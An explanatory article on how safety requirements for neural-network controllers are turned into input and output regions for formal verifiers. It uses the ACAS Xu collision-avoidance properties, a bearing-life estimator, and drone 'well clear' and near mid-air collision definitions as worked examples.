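# How safety requirements become input and output regions in neural network verification

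## How a safety requirement is stated to a neural network verifier

A neural network is a function that engineers fit to examples instead of writing by hand. It takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each action a controller could take. Fitting does not guarantee how the network behaves on inputs that nobody tried. Testing cannot cover them all, because a sensor reading that varies continuously has infinitely many possible values. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that addresses this problem with proofs. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a formal requirement on its behaviour, and tries to show either that the network meets the requirement on every input in a stated range or that some input in that range violates it.

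A safety requirement starts out in ordinary language, such as "do not collide" or "do not brake too hard." Verifiers work on numbers, so somebody has to turn the requirement into a specification, which consists of two sets of vectors.

### The question a verifier answers

Write the network as a function f that turns an input vector x into an output vector f(x). The input region X is the set of inputs over which the specification must hold. The unsafe region U is the set of outputs that it forbids. The verifier then has one question to decide:

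> Is there an x in X for which f(x) lies in U?

Such an x is a counterexample. If none exists, the network meets the specification.

Papers state the safety requirement in terms of either allowed or unsafe outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) asks whether every x in X gives an output in a set Y of allowed outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) starts from a set U of unsafe outputs. If U is everything outside Y, the two problems are equivalent. A paper can use either form, but the file given to the verifier must use a specific one.

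The problem can also be seen geometrically, using the output set, which contains f(x) for every point x in X. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, state that the network is safe exactly when this set and U have no point in common. Computing the output set exactly is extremely hard, but to prove safety it is enough to find a larger, simpler set that contains the output set and does not intersect U.

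### Boxes, half-spaces and polytopes

X and U can in principle have any shape, but in practice people build them from half-spaces. A half-space is all the points on one side of a flat boundary, described by one linear inequality c·x ≤ d, where c is a fixed vector and d is a fixed number. A polytope is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces, so a list of linear inequalities describes it. The simplest polytope is a box, which gives each coordinate its own lower and upper limit.

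*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives the small example of a network that imitates a car's adaptive cruise control. The network has three inputs: the car's own speed (0 to 50), the relative speed of the car ahead (−50 to 50) and the distance between them (0 to 150). These limits make X a three-dimensional box. The single output is an acceleration, which has to stay between −3 and 1, so the unsafe region is the union of two half-spaces, everything below −3 and everything above 1.

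Boxes also arise in local robustness, which requires a network's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a fixed distance of a known example. If distance is measured as the largest change in any single coordinate, the region around the example is a box. Liu and colleagues note that this measure is common because it gives linear constraints.

The preference for flat boundaries comes from the structure of the networks. Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple function to each sum, most often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If you already knew which of the two cases applied to every ReLU, the whole network would be linear, and with X and U both polytopes, the verifier's question would become a list of linear inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm,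 quickly decides whether such a list has a solution. Wong (2022), in *Verification*, writes the problem as minimising c·f(x) subject to Ax ≤ b and notes that nearly everything in it is linear except the ReLUs. A curved boundary would make the problem harder by adding another nonlinear part.

The ReLUs alone make verification hard, because n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete even for simple specifications, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's algorithm extends simplex and delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible. On networks with 300 ReLUs, the splits were nested far fewer than 300 levels deep.

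Although polytopes have flat sides, a finite union of them can approximate any closed and bounded set as accurately as one likes, as Liu and colleagues observe, but it may need many polytopes. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Every polytope, as defined here, is convex, but a union of polytopes often is not. Convexity is useful because verifiers based on optimisation usually add U to the problem as a constraint and need that constraint to be convex.

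### An example with three actions

Take a controller that chooses among three actions. The network returns three scores, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the lowest score wins.

The requirement "never choose action 1" forbids every output in which action 1 wins:

> y₁ ≤ y₂ and y₁ ≤ y₃

Both inequalities have to hold, so U is the intersection of two half-spaces, a single polytope. One search through it is enough.

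Now take "always choose action 1". The network breaks this requirement as soon as either rival does at least as well:

> y₂ ≤ y₁ or y₃ ≤ y₁

Here U is a union of two half-spaces and is not convex. The scores (1, 0, 4) are unsafe because action 2 has the lowest score, and (1, 4, 0) are unsafe because action 3 does. Their midpoint, (1, 2, 2), is safe because action 1 has the lowest score. Polytopes are convex, so any polytope that contains the first two points also contains the third. The usual remedy is to run a separate query for each half-space and accept the requirement only if neither query has a counterexample. With five actions there would be four queries. *DNNV*, a tool by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), automates this kind of rewriting by turning one complicated specification into an equivalent set of simpler ones that a given verifier can handle.

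Both versions of U include ties, which is the cautious choice because other software determines what happens when two scores are equal.

### Why the file describes the failure

A requirement states that for all inputs x in X, f(x) is not in U. A verifier looks for one input that breaks the requirement, so the file it reads has to describe the failure, and whoever writes the file has to negate the requirement first. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, read specifications as "definitions of counterexamples" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

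The constraints below are for "never choose action 1" in a network with one input between 0 and 1. Variable numbering starts at zero, so Y_0 is the score of action 1.

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
```

For "always choose action 1", a single line replaces the last two:

```
(assert (or (<= Y_1 Y_0) (<= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Suppose an engineer wants the network always to choose action 1 and writes that requirement without negating it, as y₁ ≤ y₂ and y₁ ≤ y₃. This is exactly the first file, so the verifier would check the opposite requirement, and a successful proof would establish that the network never chooses action 1. A syntax checker would not catch the mistake, since both files are well formed.

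Demarchi and colleagues describe the same file format in terms of a "safe zone" that the output should stay inside. Their cruise-control formula lists the allowed accelerations (the sentence explaining it gives the range as −1 to 3, with the signs reversed), whereas an entrant in the competition would have to list the forbidden ones.

### What "proved", "violated" and "timeout" mean

Verifiers usually report results in terms from logic. "Unsatisfiable" means that no input fits the file's description of a violation, so the specification is proved. "Satisfiable" means that the verifier found such an input, so the specification is violated. "Timeout" and "unknown" mean that the verifier reached no conclusion, so the network may be safe or unsafe. When Katz and colleagues checked one specification on 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, they got 41 proofs and four timeouts.

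A verifier can fail to reach a conclusion even when a simple network is safe. Suppose a network chooses the action with the lowest score and must never choose action 1. Let x run from 0 to 1 and let the scores be y₁ = x + 2, y₂ = x + 1.5 and y₃ = 5. The network is safe because y₂ is always half a point lower than y₁. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each score computes that y₁ lies between 2 and 3 and y₂ between 1.5 and 2.5. These ranges allow the scores (2, 2.5, 5), which would select action 1, although no input produces them. Splitting the input interval into quarters solves the problem, because the lowest possible y₁ on each quarter is above the highest possible y₂. Xiang and colleagues use the unsafe region to decide which splits are worth making. Large networks require so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

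In the main track of the 2026 competition, the best verifier settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A correct result earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150, reflecting the harm a wrong answer would do in practice.

Counterexamples warrant more trust than proofs because anyone can check one by running the network on it. The 2026 organisers did this and required the input to lie in X, with no allowance for rounding. A proof depends on the verifier having no bugs, and eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked its counterexample. These eight gave from one such answer (the winner) to 955 (an unfinished prototype). Many verifiers also do not account for the rounding that occurs when computers store real numbers. Ladner and colleagues name independently checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

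Even a correct proof covers only the sets X and U given in the file. The network may still produce bad outputs for inputs outside X, or bad outputs that the specification's author left out of U. For example, a network that always picks action 2 satisfies "never choose action 1", however bad action 2 is. If a typing error sets an input's lower limit above its upper limit, X is empty and every specification about it can be proved.

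### The VNN-LIB language

Early verifiers had no common format for specifications. In 2021, Shriver and colleagues listed the formats of 13 verifiers, two of which, Reluplex and Neurify, had specifications built into their code. VNN-LIB gave the field a shared format. A VNN-LIB specification is a text file of assertions like those above, written in a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard language for programs that decide logical formulas. The network is stored in a separate file in ONNX, a common exchange format for machine-learning models.

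Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was simple, which made it easy to adopt, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four gaps. It had no formal grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. It could not specify whether numbers were exact reals or the rounded numbers that computers use. It also had no formal semantics, meaning no precise rule for deriving the mathematical problem from the text. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, add that a one-line robustness definition takes a couple of thousand lines in this format when applied to an input of 792 numbers.

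People worked around the format's limits by changing the network. One competition benchmark needed to compare the output with a linear function of the input, so its designers added a connection that carries the input through to the output. Another, on power grids, needed sines and cosines, which the format lacks, so its designers built them into the network. These changes let the verifiers run, but the network in the file then differs slightly from the one that will be deployed.

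*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and the competition first used it in 2026. Users can now declare several networks, or the same network twice, so they can state requirements about pairs of inputs, for instance that a nearer obstacle never leads to weaker braking. Networks can have several inputs and outputs, and assertions can refer to values inside a network as well as to its inputs and outputs. Every variable has a declared number type, and the type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, at the risk of an unsound answer. Roy and colleagues supply the missing grammar and semantics, which they formalised in Agda, a proof assistant. All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0.

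The new version still defines a query as the question of whether some input makes all the assertions true, so whoever writes the query must still negate the safety requirement.

### Where the regions could come from

No file format can supply the numbers that define X and U. Cordeiro and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the distance between quantities that are meaningful to people and the vectors a network receives and returns. There are several competing ideas about how to bridge it.

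One way to choose the input and output regions is to ask domain experts, because the people who designed a system know best which outputs are wrong in which situations. Another is to derive the regions from physics and operating limits, which do not depend on an expert's memory. In image recognition, nobody can specify every possible picture of a stop sign, so researchers start with pictures whose label is beyond dispute and draw a small region around each. Others fit the boundary to data, reasoning that a learned boundary can follow shapes too intricate for a person to specify. For harmful language, some researchers draw the region among a model's internal activation vectors, or among vectors that encode sentences, where differences in meaning may appear as differences in position. Sceptics argue that whether a sentence does harm depends on who reads it and what they do with it, so no set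 of vectors captures the requirement and effort should go into other safeguards.

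## Regions written by domain experts: the aircraft collision avoidance properties

Domain experts can write the regions without looking at any training data, which is the main argument for having them do it. A test set often has the same gaps and errors as the training set, and a rule written from knowledge of the system can expose them. People can also challenge a written region. A regulator who reads "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" can ask why the range stops at 1,800 and insist on a wider one.

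The argument is strongest when every input is a quantity that engineers already work with, such as a distance or a speed. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, proposes starting with networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings, each with a known minimum and maximum, and leaving networks that process images for later. Cofer thinks the simpler networks could be approved for even the most safety-critical functions on an aircraft.

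### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, developed in response to midair collisions. ACAS X is a newer design meant to replace it, and ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft. Its developers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of decisions based on uncertain sensor data. They used this model to compute a table of scores for each possible advisory in each situation.

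The table was far too large to carry on board. It covered about 120 million situations and originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to a member of the Intel Labs group that sponsored the verification work (decomposition.al, 2017). Even a thinned-out version took more than 2 GB. Researchers therefore trained a network to reproduce the table's scores, penalizing it more for missing a necessary turn than for advising an unnecessary one. They later replaced this network with 45 small ones totaling less than 3 MB.

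Seven numbers describe a situation. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers restricted to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. That gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. The remaining five numbers are the inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), from 0 to 60,760 feet
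- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, measured counterclockwise from the aircraft's own nose, from −π to π radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, also from −π to π
- the aircraft's own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second

Each network returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. COC means that no turn is necessary. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

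These networks are early prototypes, but they are small and their inputs are easy to interpret, so researchers still test verifiers on them. Ladner and colleagues list them in the main track of the 2026 competition.

### The properties as written

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. They were well placed to do so because two of the five, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had also worked on the 2016 paper that first replaced the table with a network. The properties were meant to check that the networks advise no unnecessary turns, give consistent advisories within a region, and advise no strong turns when the aircraft have plenty of vertical separation.

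The table below gives nine of the ten properties. Property 2 has the same input region as property 1 but a different output requirement. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Any input not listed in a row can take any value.

| Property | In words | Input region | Required output | Result in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The intruder is distant and much slower | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; own speed ≥ 1,145; intruder speed ≤ 60 | COC score at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
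| 3 | The intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800; θ from −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; own speed ≥ 980; intruder speed ≥ 960 | COC does not have the lowest score | Proved on 42 networks |
| 4 | The intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the aircraft | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800; θ from −0.06 to 0.06; ψ = 0; own speed ≥ 1,000; intruder speed from 700 to 800 | COC does not have the lowest score | Proved on 42 networks |
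| 5 | The intruder is near and approaching from the left | ρ from 250 to 400; θ from 0.2 to 0.4; ψ from −π to −π + 0.005; own speed from 100 to 400; intruder speed from 0 to 400 | Strong right has the lowest score | Proved on 1 network |
| 6 | The intruder is sufficiently far away | ρ from 12,000 to 62,000; θ at least 0.7 to either side; ψ from −π to −π + 0.005 | COC has the lowest score | Proved on 1 network |
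| 7 | Vertical separation is large | Every input | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | Timeout on 1 network |
| 8 | Vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left | θ from −π to −0.75π; ψ from −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds ≥ 600 | COC or weak left has the lowest score | Violated on 1 network |
| 9 | An intruder is nearby, and the previous advisory was weak right | ρ from 2,000 to 7,000; θ from −0.4 to −0.14; ψ from −π to −π + 0.01; own speed from 100 to 150; intruder speed from 0 to 150 | Strong left has the lowest score | Proved on 1 network |
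| 10 | The intruder is far away | ρ from 36,000 to 60,760; θ from 0.7 to π; ψ from −π to −π + 0.01; own speed from 900 to 1,200; intruder speed from 600 to 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | Proved on 1 network |

The regions are often much narrower than their descriptions. Property 6 is about an intruder that is "sufficiently far away", but its region also requires the intruder to be at least 40 degrees off the aircraft's nose and flying within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction. In property 5, "approaching from the left" means between 11 and 23 degrees left of the nose, again on an almost exactly opposite heading.

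Some of the expert knowledge is in the choice of networks. Katz and colleagues checked properties 3 and 4 on 42 networks, leaving out the three used when the previous advisory was COC and the loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away. They do not explain the omission, but the account on decomposition.al suggests a reason. If an intruder straight ahead is far above or below, it has no time to close the vertical gap, so COC is the right advisory. Someone working only from the English description could easily run either property on all 45 networks, as some later users did.

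Even "does not have the lowest score" requires a decision about ties. CAISAR is a program that passes one specification to several verifiers, and its tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* writes the output condition of property 3 in two ways. One version allows COC to tie for the lowest score, and the other does not.

Later tools settled the cases that had timed out. Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, report that a verifier called nnenum proved property 1 on all 45 networks. Their own program looks only for counterexamples, sampling inputs and repeatedly narrowing the search around the most promising ones. It found a counterexample to property 7, and nnenum also reported a violation. To tell whether the network or the property is at fault, someone has to look up what the original table advises in the same situation.

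Katz and colleagues checked property 8, which covers an intruder behind the aircraft and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds left before the two lose vertical separation. The previous advisory was weak left, so the network should either continue the weak left turn or return to clear of conflict (COC). The verifier found an input for which the network gave different advice, which was inconsistent with the table. The researchers decided to retrain the network, whereas they judged the violations of property 2 acceptable.

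This result is good evidence that expert-written regions are useful. Experts based the property on their understanding of how the system should behave, and checking it revealed a real departure from the intended design. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, but the verifier found an exact input that triggers it.

Cofer describes a similar result for a collision avoidance network from Boeing. A verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

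### Where the numbers came from

Property 1 defines a distant intruder as one at least 55,947.691 feet away. Katz and colleagues do not explain this number, which no pilot or air traffic controller would choose. It makes sense only in the scaled coordinates that the networks use.

Documentation for the network files on GitHub explains that each file stores a mean and a range for every input. Before running the network, the user has to subtract the mean and divide by the range. A copy of one such file on auro.re has a mean of 19,791.091 and a range of 60,261 for distance. The means for the aircraft's own speed and the intruder's speed are 650 and 600, and their ranges are 1,100 and 1,200, the full width of each input. The three limits in property 1 then become:

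> (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6
>
> (1,145 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.45
>
> (60 − 600) / 1,200 = −0.45

The three scaled limits in property 1 are exact round numbers, and CAISAR's tutorial writes the property with the same limits. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Whoever wrote the property almost certainly picked convenient points on the network's scale and converted them back to feet.

Both speeds run from −0.5 to 0.5 in scaled coordinates, so "significantly slower" means the aircraft's own speed is in the top 5% of its range and the intruder's is in the bottom 5%. The aircraft is flying at 1,256 km/h or more, slightly above the speed of sound at sea level, and the intruder at 66 km/h or less. This region is a corner of the input box, and such encounters are probably rare in practice.

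The other limits have mixed origins. In property 3, the minimum speeds of 980 and 960 feet per second both equal 0.3 in scaled coordinates, although they look like two separate judgements. The distances and angles in that property are round only in feet and radians. All the limits in property 4 are round in physical units. The score limit of 1,500 in property 1 is round on the original scale but is about 3.991 in scaled coordinates.

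This doesn't make the properties wrong or the proofs invalid, but it limits what anyone can learn about flying from the numbers. An expert can say with confidence that a distant, slow intruder calls for no turn, but the boundary of 55,947.691 feet in property 1 was chosen for convenience. Nothing about air traffic changes at that distance, and a limit of 50,000 feet might have worked equally well.

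### How much of the input space a property covers

The size of property 3's region relative to the whole input box is easy to calculate. For each input, divide the width that the property allows by the full width, then multiply the five fractions:

> 300/60,760 × 0.12/2π × 0.0416/2π × 220/1,100 × 240/1,200 ≈ 0.000000025

The region of property 3 covers about 25 parts per billion of the input box, compared with about 30 for property 9 and 6 for property 5. The region of property 4 has no volume, because it requires the two headings to be exactly equal. The larger regions cover about 3 parts in 100,000 (property 10), 2 in 10,000 (property 1), 5 in 10,000 (property 6) and 1 in 1,000 (property 8). Property 7 covers the whole box.

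A small share of the input box is not a defect in itself. With five inputs, a region that spans a tenth of each input's range covers only one part in 100,000 of the box. Measuring by volume also gives every combination of inputs equal weight, although the aircraft are far apart or flying away from each other in most of the box and dangerous encounters occupy only a small part of it.

Experts also have a good reason to keep a region small. A specification allows no exceptions, so the required output must be beyond dispute at every point in the region. When a fast intruder is straight ahead and closing, COC is clearly wrong. If the region also included intruders slightly to one side or a little farther away, some of them would pass safely, and the rule would forbid correct advisories.

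Another reason was the speed of verifiers at the time. Property 3 took an average of 11 minutes per network, while property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on property 7 partly to its large input region. Of the nine properties in the table, only the two with the largest regions turned out to be violated. This is what one would expect if larger regions give a network more opportunities to fail, but nine cases are too few to prove it, and the properties also have different output requirements.

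Still, property 3 leaves out a lot that its description seems to include. An encounter at 1,900 feet is outside the region, and so is one in which both aircraft fly at 900 feet per second. A head-on intruder has a heading of π, which is the same direction as −π. The region includes headings just below π but not those just above −π, so it covers intruders whose course deviates slightly to one side but not those that deviate slightly to the other. The output requirement is also weak, because it rules out only COC and accepts any turn in either direction.

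A bigger limitation is that the region covers only the last second before the aircraft pass or collide. Inside it, they are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. ACAS X issues one advisory per second, so the proof covers only the last possible advisory. In the time that remains, a strong turn would move the aircraft about 22 feet sideways. Earlier advisories, which could still prevent a collision at these speeds, are issued at distances outside the region.

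The ten properties do not include the requirement that most people would start with, which CAISAR's tutorial suggests guaranteeing: that the system will "never output an advisory that may result in a collision". Writing that region requires calculating which advisories lead to a collision from which positions, which depends on how aircraft move, so a general sense of what good advice looks like is not enough. Proofs of all ten properties would not rule out collisions, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) shows that an aircraft that follows the networks' advice can still collide with another.

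### The remaining life of a bearing

For ACAS Xu, the experts could consult a table of correct answers. A project by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace applied the same approach without such a table. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the project's report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (April 2023). The project's test case is a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Ground crews use the estimate for maintenance, so an error is less immediately dangerous than a bad turn advisory.

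The network reads measurements from several sensors over a window of time. An engineer looking at such a window would struggle to name the correct number of remaining hours, but can say how the estimate should behave. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) therefore formalise what they call non-functional requirements, such as stability (small changes in the input should not cause large changes in the estimate) and monotonicity.

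Collins Aerospace contributed three of these networks to the verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues describe the networks' properties. The if-then properties resemble those for ACAS Xu. If certain inputs lie in given ranges, the estimated life must lie in an expected range. Engineers must therefore specify the expected answer, although a range is easier to defend than a single number.

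Monotonicity is harder to express. Bearings do not repair themselves, so readings that indicate more wear should not produce a longer estimate. This requirement compares two inputs, but the specification format of the time allowed only one, so the property fixes the other as a recorded example. The input region contains versions of that example with readings shifted towards more wear, by between 5% and 20% in the competition. If the network estimates 400 hours for the recorded example, the unsafe region is every estimate above 400 hours, which is a single half-space.

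Fixing one input also narrows the requirement, because engineers want monotonicity for every bearing but the specification covers only the surroundings of one recorded example. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) checks such local properties around the points of its test dataset. It leaves to future work the empirical evidence that these local checks can adequately replace the global requirement, and a mathematical bound on the resulting error. Until then, a network could pass every check and still violate the requirement somewhere between the test points.

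These checks cover only inputs near examples in the dataset, so the written properties also depend on data. That weakens one reason for using expert knowledge, which is that it can reveal what a dataset misses. The two people Kirov and Rollini thank for feedback on the estimator and its properties also supplied the bearing data.

EASA concludes that formal methods can check a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks. In the competition, a script picks test points at random, the robustness properties change 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and the if-then properties vary in difficulty with the width of their ranges. These settings give verifiers a good mix of easy and hard problems, but to approve a network for use on real aircraft, a regulator would need widths based on sensor error and how fast bearings wear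 out.

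## Regions derived from physics and operating limits

None of the ten ACAS Xu properties is stated in terms of collisions, and at least one has a boundary that somebody probably chose because it was a round number on the network's internal scale. Engineers can instead calculate the region. They define failure as a set of physical states, write down the system's equations of motion, and work out which actions lead to failure from which states.

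The main advantage of deriving a region from physics is that anyone can repeat the calculation. A regulator who doubts that a car needs 50 metres to stop can look up the assumed deceleration, change it and get a new answer. A limit of 55,947.691 feet can't be checked this way because there is no calculation to repeat. A calculated region also includes every state that leads to failure under the equations, whether or not an expert would have thought of it.

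### The near mid-air collision cylinder

Researchers usually define failure between two aircraft as a near mid-air collision rather than contact, because collisions are rare and most simulations treat an aircraft as a point with no size. In simulation work, a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same time, less than 100 feet apart vertically. The failure set is therefore a cylinder centered on one aircraft, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet tall, which the other aircraft must not enter.

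US aviation took decades to settle on these numbers, as Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) recount in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. A study group set up in 1968 used a single distance of 500 feet in any direction. In 1979 a task force of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a limit of 100 feet for the most serious category, in which only luck prevents a collision. Other researchers in the 1970s used 250 feet, or tried distances from 300 to 1,500 feet. The cylinder dates from a 1983 safety study of the TCAS collision avoidance system. People who worked on TCAS told Weinert and colleagues that aircraft size was a main consideration and the rounding of altimeter readings a minor one. Weinert and colleagues found no technical reason in the literature for making the cylinder five times as wide as it is tall.

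Incident reports still use the older definitions. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics lists a reported near collision as "critical" if the aircraft came within 100 feet of each other, with no separate horizontal and vertical limits. Two aircraft that pass 300 feet apart at the same altitude are inside the simulation cylinder but would not be listed as critical.

The cylinder also has to serve as a proxy for real collisions. By convention, at most one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision, and later estimates put the share lower. The convention doesn't hold for small drones, because two of them can pass well inside the cylinder without touching. Weinert and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest cylinder that keeps the ratio at about one in ten for aircraft with wingspans of up to 25 feet. Their smallest candidate has limits of 50 feet horizontally, the sum of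 two such wingspans, and 15 feet vertically, which gives it less than 1/600 of the original volume. Of about 300,000 simulated encounters between drones, 77% entered the original cylinder and 9% the small one.

The failure set is therefore a convention, but it is based on physical reasons. This gives it a firmer basis than a boundary chosen for convenience, because we can use those reasons to tell when the numbers need to change.

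### Turning "well clear" into numbers

Pilots must also remain "well clear" of other aircraft, but US regulations do not define the term. In *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011) say the vagueness was probably deliberate, to leave room for a pilot's judgement. A drone has no pilot on board to judge, so its detect-and-avoid system needs a definition that a computer can evaluate.

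Weibel and colleagues proposed defining the boundary of "well clear" as the point where the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable. To measure the risk, they simulated ten million pairs of flight paths in which neither aircraft tried to avoid the other, using a statistical model built from a year of US radar data. For each relative position, they counted how often the encounter led to a near mid-air collision. With an intruder 4,000 feet directly ahead at the same altitude, 10% of encounters did. The 5% contour reached about 8,000 feet ahead but only about 200 feet above, which suggested that a fixed altitude limit would be a good approximation.

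Distance alone is a poor guide, because a fast intruder at 10,000 feet can be more urgent than a slow one at 5,000. The natural remedy is to divide the distance r by the closing speed c, which gives the time left. But two aircraft flying almost side by side have a tiny closing speed and so a very long time left, and a sudden turn by either one could bring them together within seconds. TCAS deals with this by using a modified time:

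> τ = (r² − D²) / (r · c) if r is at least D, and τ = 0 if r is less than D

The constant D is a minimum distance, inside which the time counts as zero however slowly the aircraft converge. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria*, used this formula to test three definitions of "well clear". In one of them, two aircraft have lost separation when three conditions hold together:

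- τ is between 0 and 35 seconds, with D = 4,000 feet
- their predicted horizontal distance at the closest point is at most 4,000 feet
- their altitudes differ by at most 450 feet

The first condition makes the region grow with closing speed. Solving τ = 35 for r gives a boundary of 4,000 feet at zero closing speed, about 6,100 feet at 100 feet per second, and about 15,100 feet at 400 feet per second. The boundary is a curve, so a verifier that accepts only linear inequalities cannot use it directly.

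The table compares this definition with other candidates. The last column gives the chance that a loss of separation leads to a near mid-air collision if nobody reacts.

| Intended for | Time limit (s) | Horizontal limit (ft) | Vertical limit (ft) | Near-collision risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones near crewed aircraft | 30, plus 20 for altitude | 6,000 | 475 | 1.5% |
| Drones near crewed aircraft | 35 | 4,000 | 700 | 1.5% |
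| Drones near crewed aircraft | 35 | 4,000 | 450 | Not tuned separately |
| Drones near aircraft without transponders | 15 | 2,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Drones near aircraft without transponders | none | 2,200 | 450 | 5% |
| Drones near aircraft without transponders | 15 | 1,500 | 450 | 6.9% |
| Drones near aircraft without transponders | 25 | 2,500 | 450 | 3.7% |

A US government research panel tuned the first two rows to the same risk of 1.5%. By convention, at most one near collision in ten is an actual collision, so this risk means at most 15 collisions per 10,000 losses of separation if no one takes avoiding action. The third row differs from the second only in its vertical limit. Johnson and colleagues explain that air traffic controllers accept a vertical distance of 500 feet between certain flights, so a 700-foot limit would have counted permitted traffic as a violation. The draft industry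 standard for detect-and-avoid equipment adopted 450 feet to fit this practice. The smaller region probably carries a risk higher than 1.5%, since it leaves out the encounters with the most vertical separation.

The last four rows come from NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019). They apply to aircraft that do not broadcast their position, which a drone has to find with its own radar. In *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft*, Cone, Wu and Lee explain that the earlier work behind these candidates considered collision risk for slow drones with small, cheap radars, and the range at which those drones have to start their manoeuvre. A larger region would have required a better radar. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-Cooperative Aircraft* reports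 comparable safety for all four, but better alerting for the plain cylinder with no time limit.

Small drones have a simpler volume of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. In 2017 the pilots' association AOPA reported that the researchers had compared the resulting risk with that of nuclear power plants, and noted that the conclusions still needed validation. Edmonds (2021), in *Demonstrating an Equivalent Level of Safety for sUAS in Shielded Environments*, objects that the volume makes no allowance for flying close to a building or power line, where crewed aircraft do not fly. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, the FAA reopened public comment on the detect-and-avoid part of its proposed drone rule in January 2026 and submitted a draft for review in July.

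Simulation can establish that a given volume carries a risk of 1.5% or 5%, but not which of these is acceptable. The accepted risk differed by a factor of more than three depending on what equipment the drone could carry.

### From a failure set to a region for each action

The network has to avoid advisories that lead to an intruder entering the cylinder, because advice is useless once the intruder is inside. Engineers therefore calculate backwards from the failure set to get a specification for the network.

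K denotes the failure set. If the controller makes a decision at regular intervals, the equations of motion give the next state for each current state and action.

1. Start with K.
2. Add every state from which all available actions lead into the set.
3. Repeat until no new states appear. The result, C, contains every state from which failure is unavoidable.
4. For each action a, collect the states outside C from which a leads into C. Call this set B(a).

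C is a backward reachable set. In B(a), action a is a mistake because it makes an avoidable failure unavoidable. The specification has B(a) as its input region and "the network chooses a" as its unsafe output region. The physics determines the input region, while the output region still needs only one linear inequality for each rival action, as in the three-action example.

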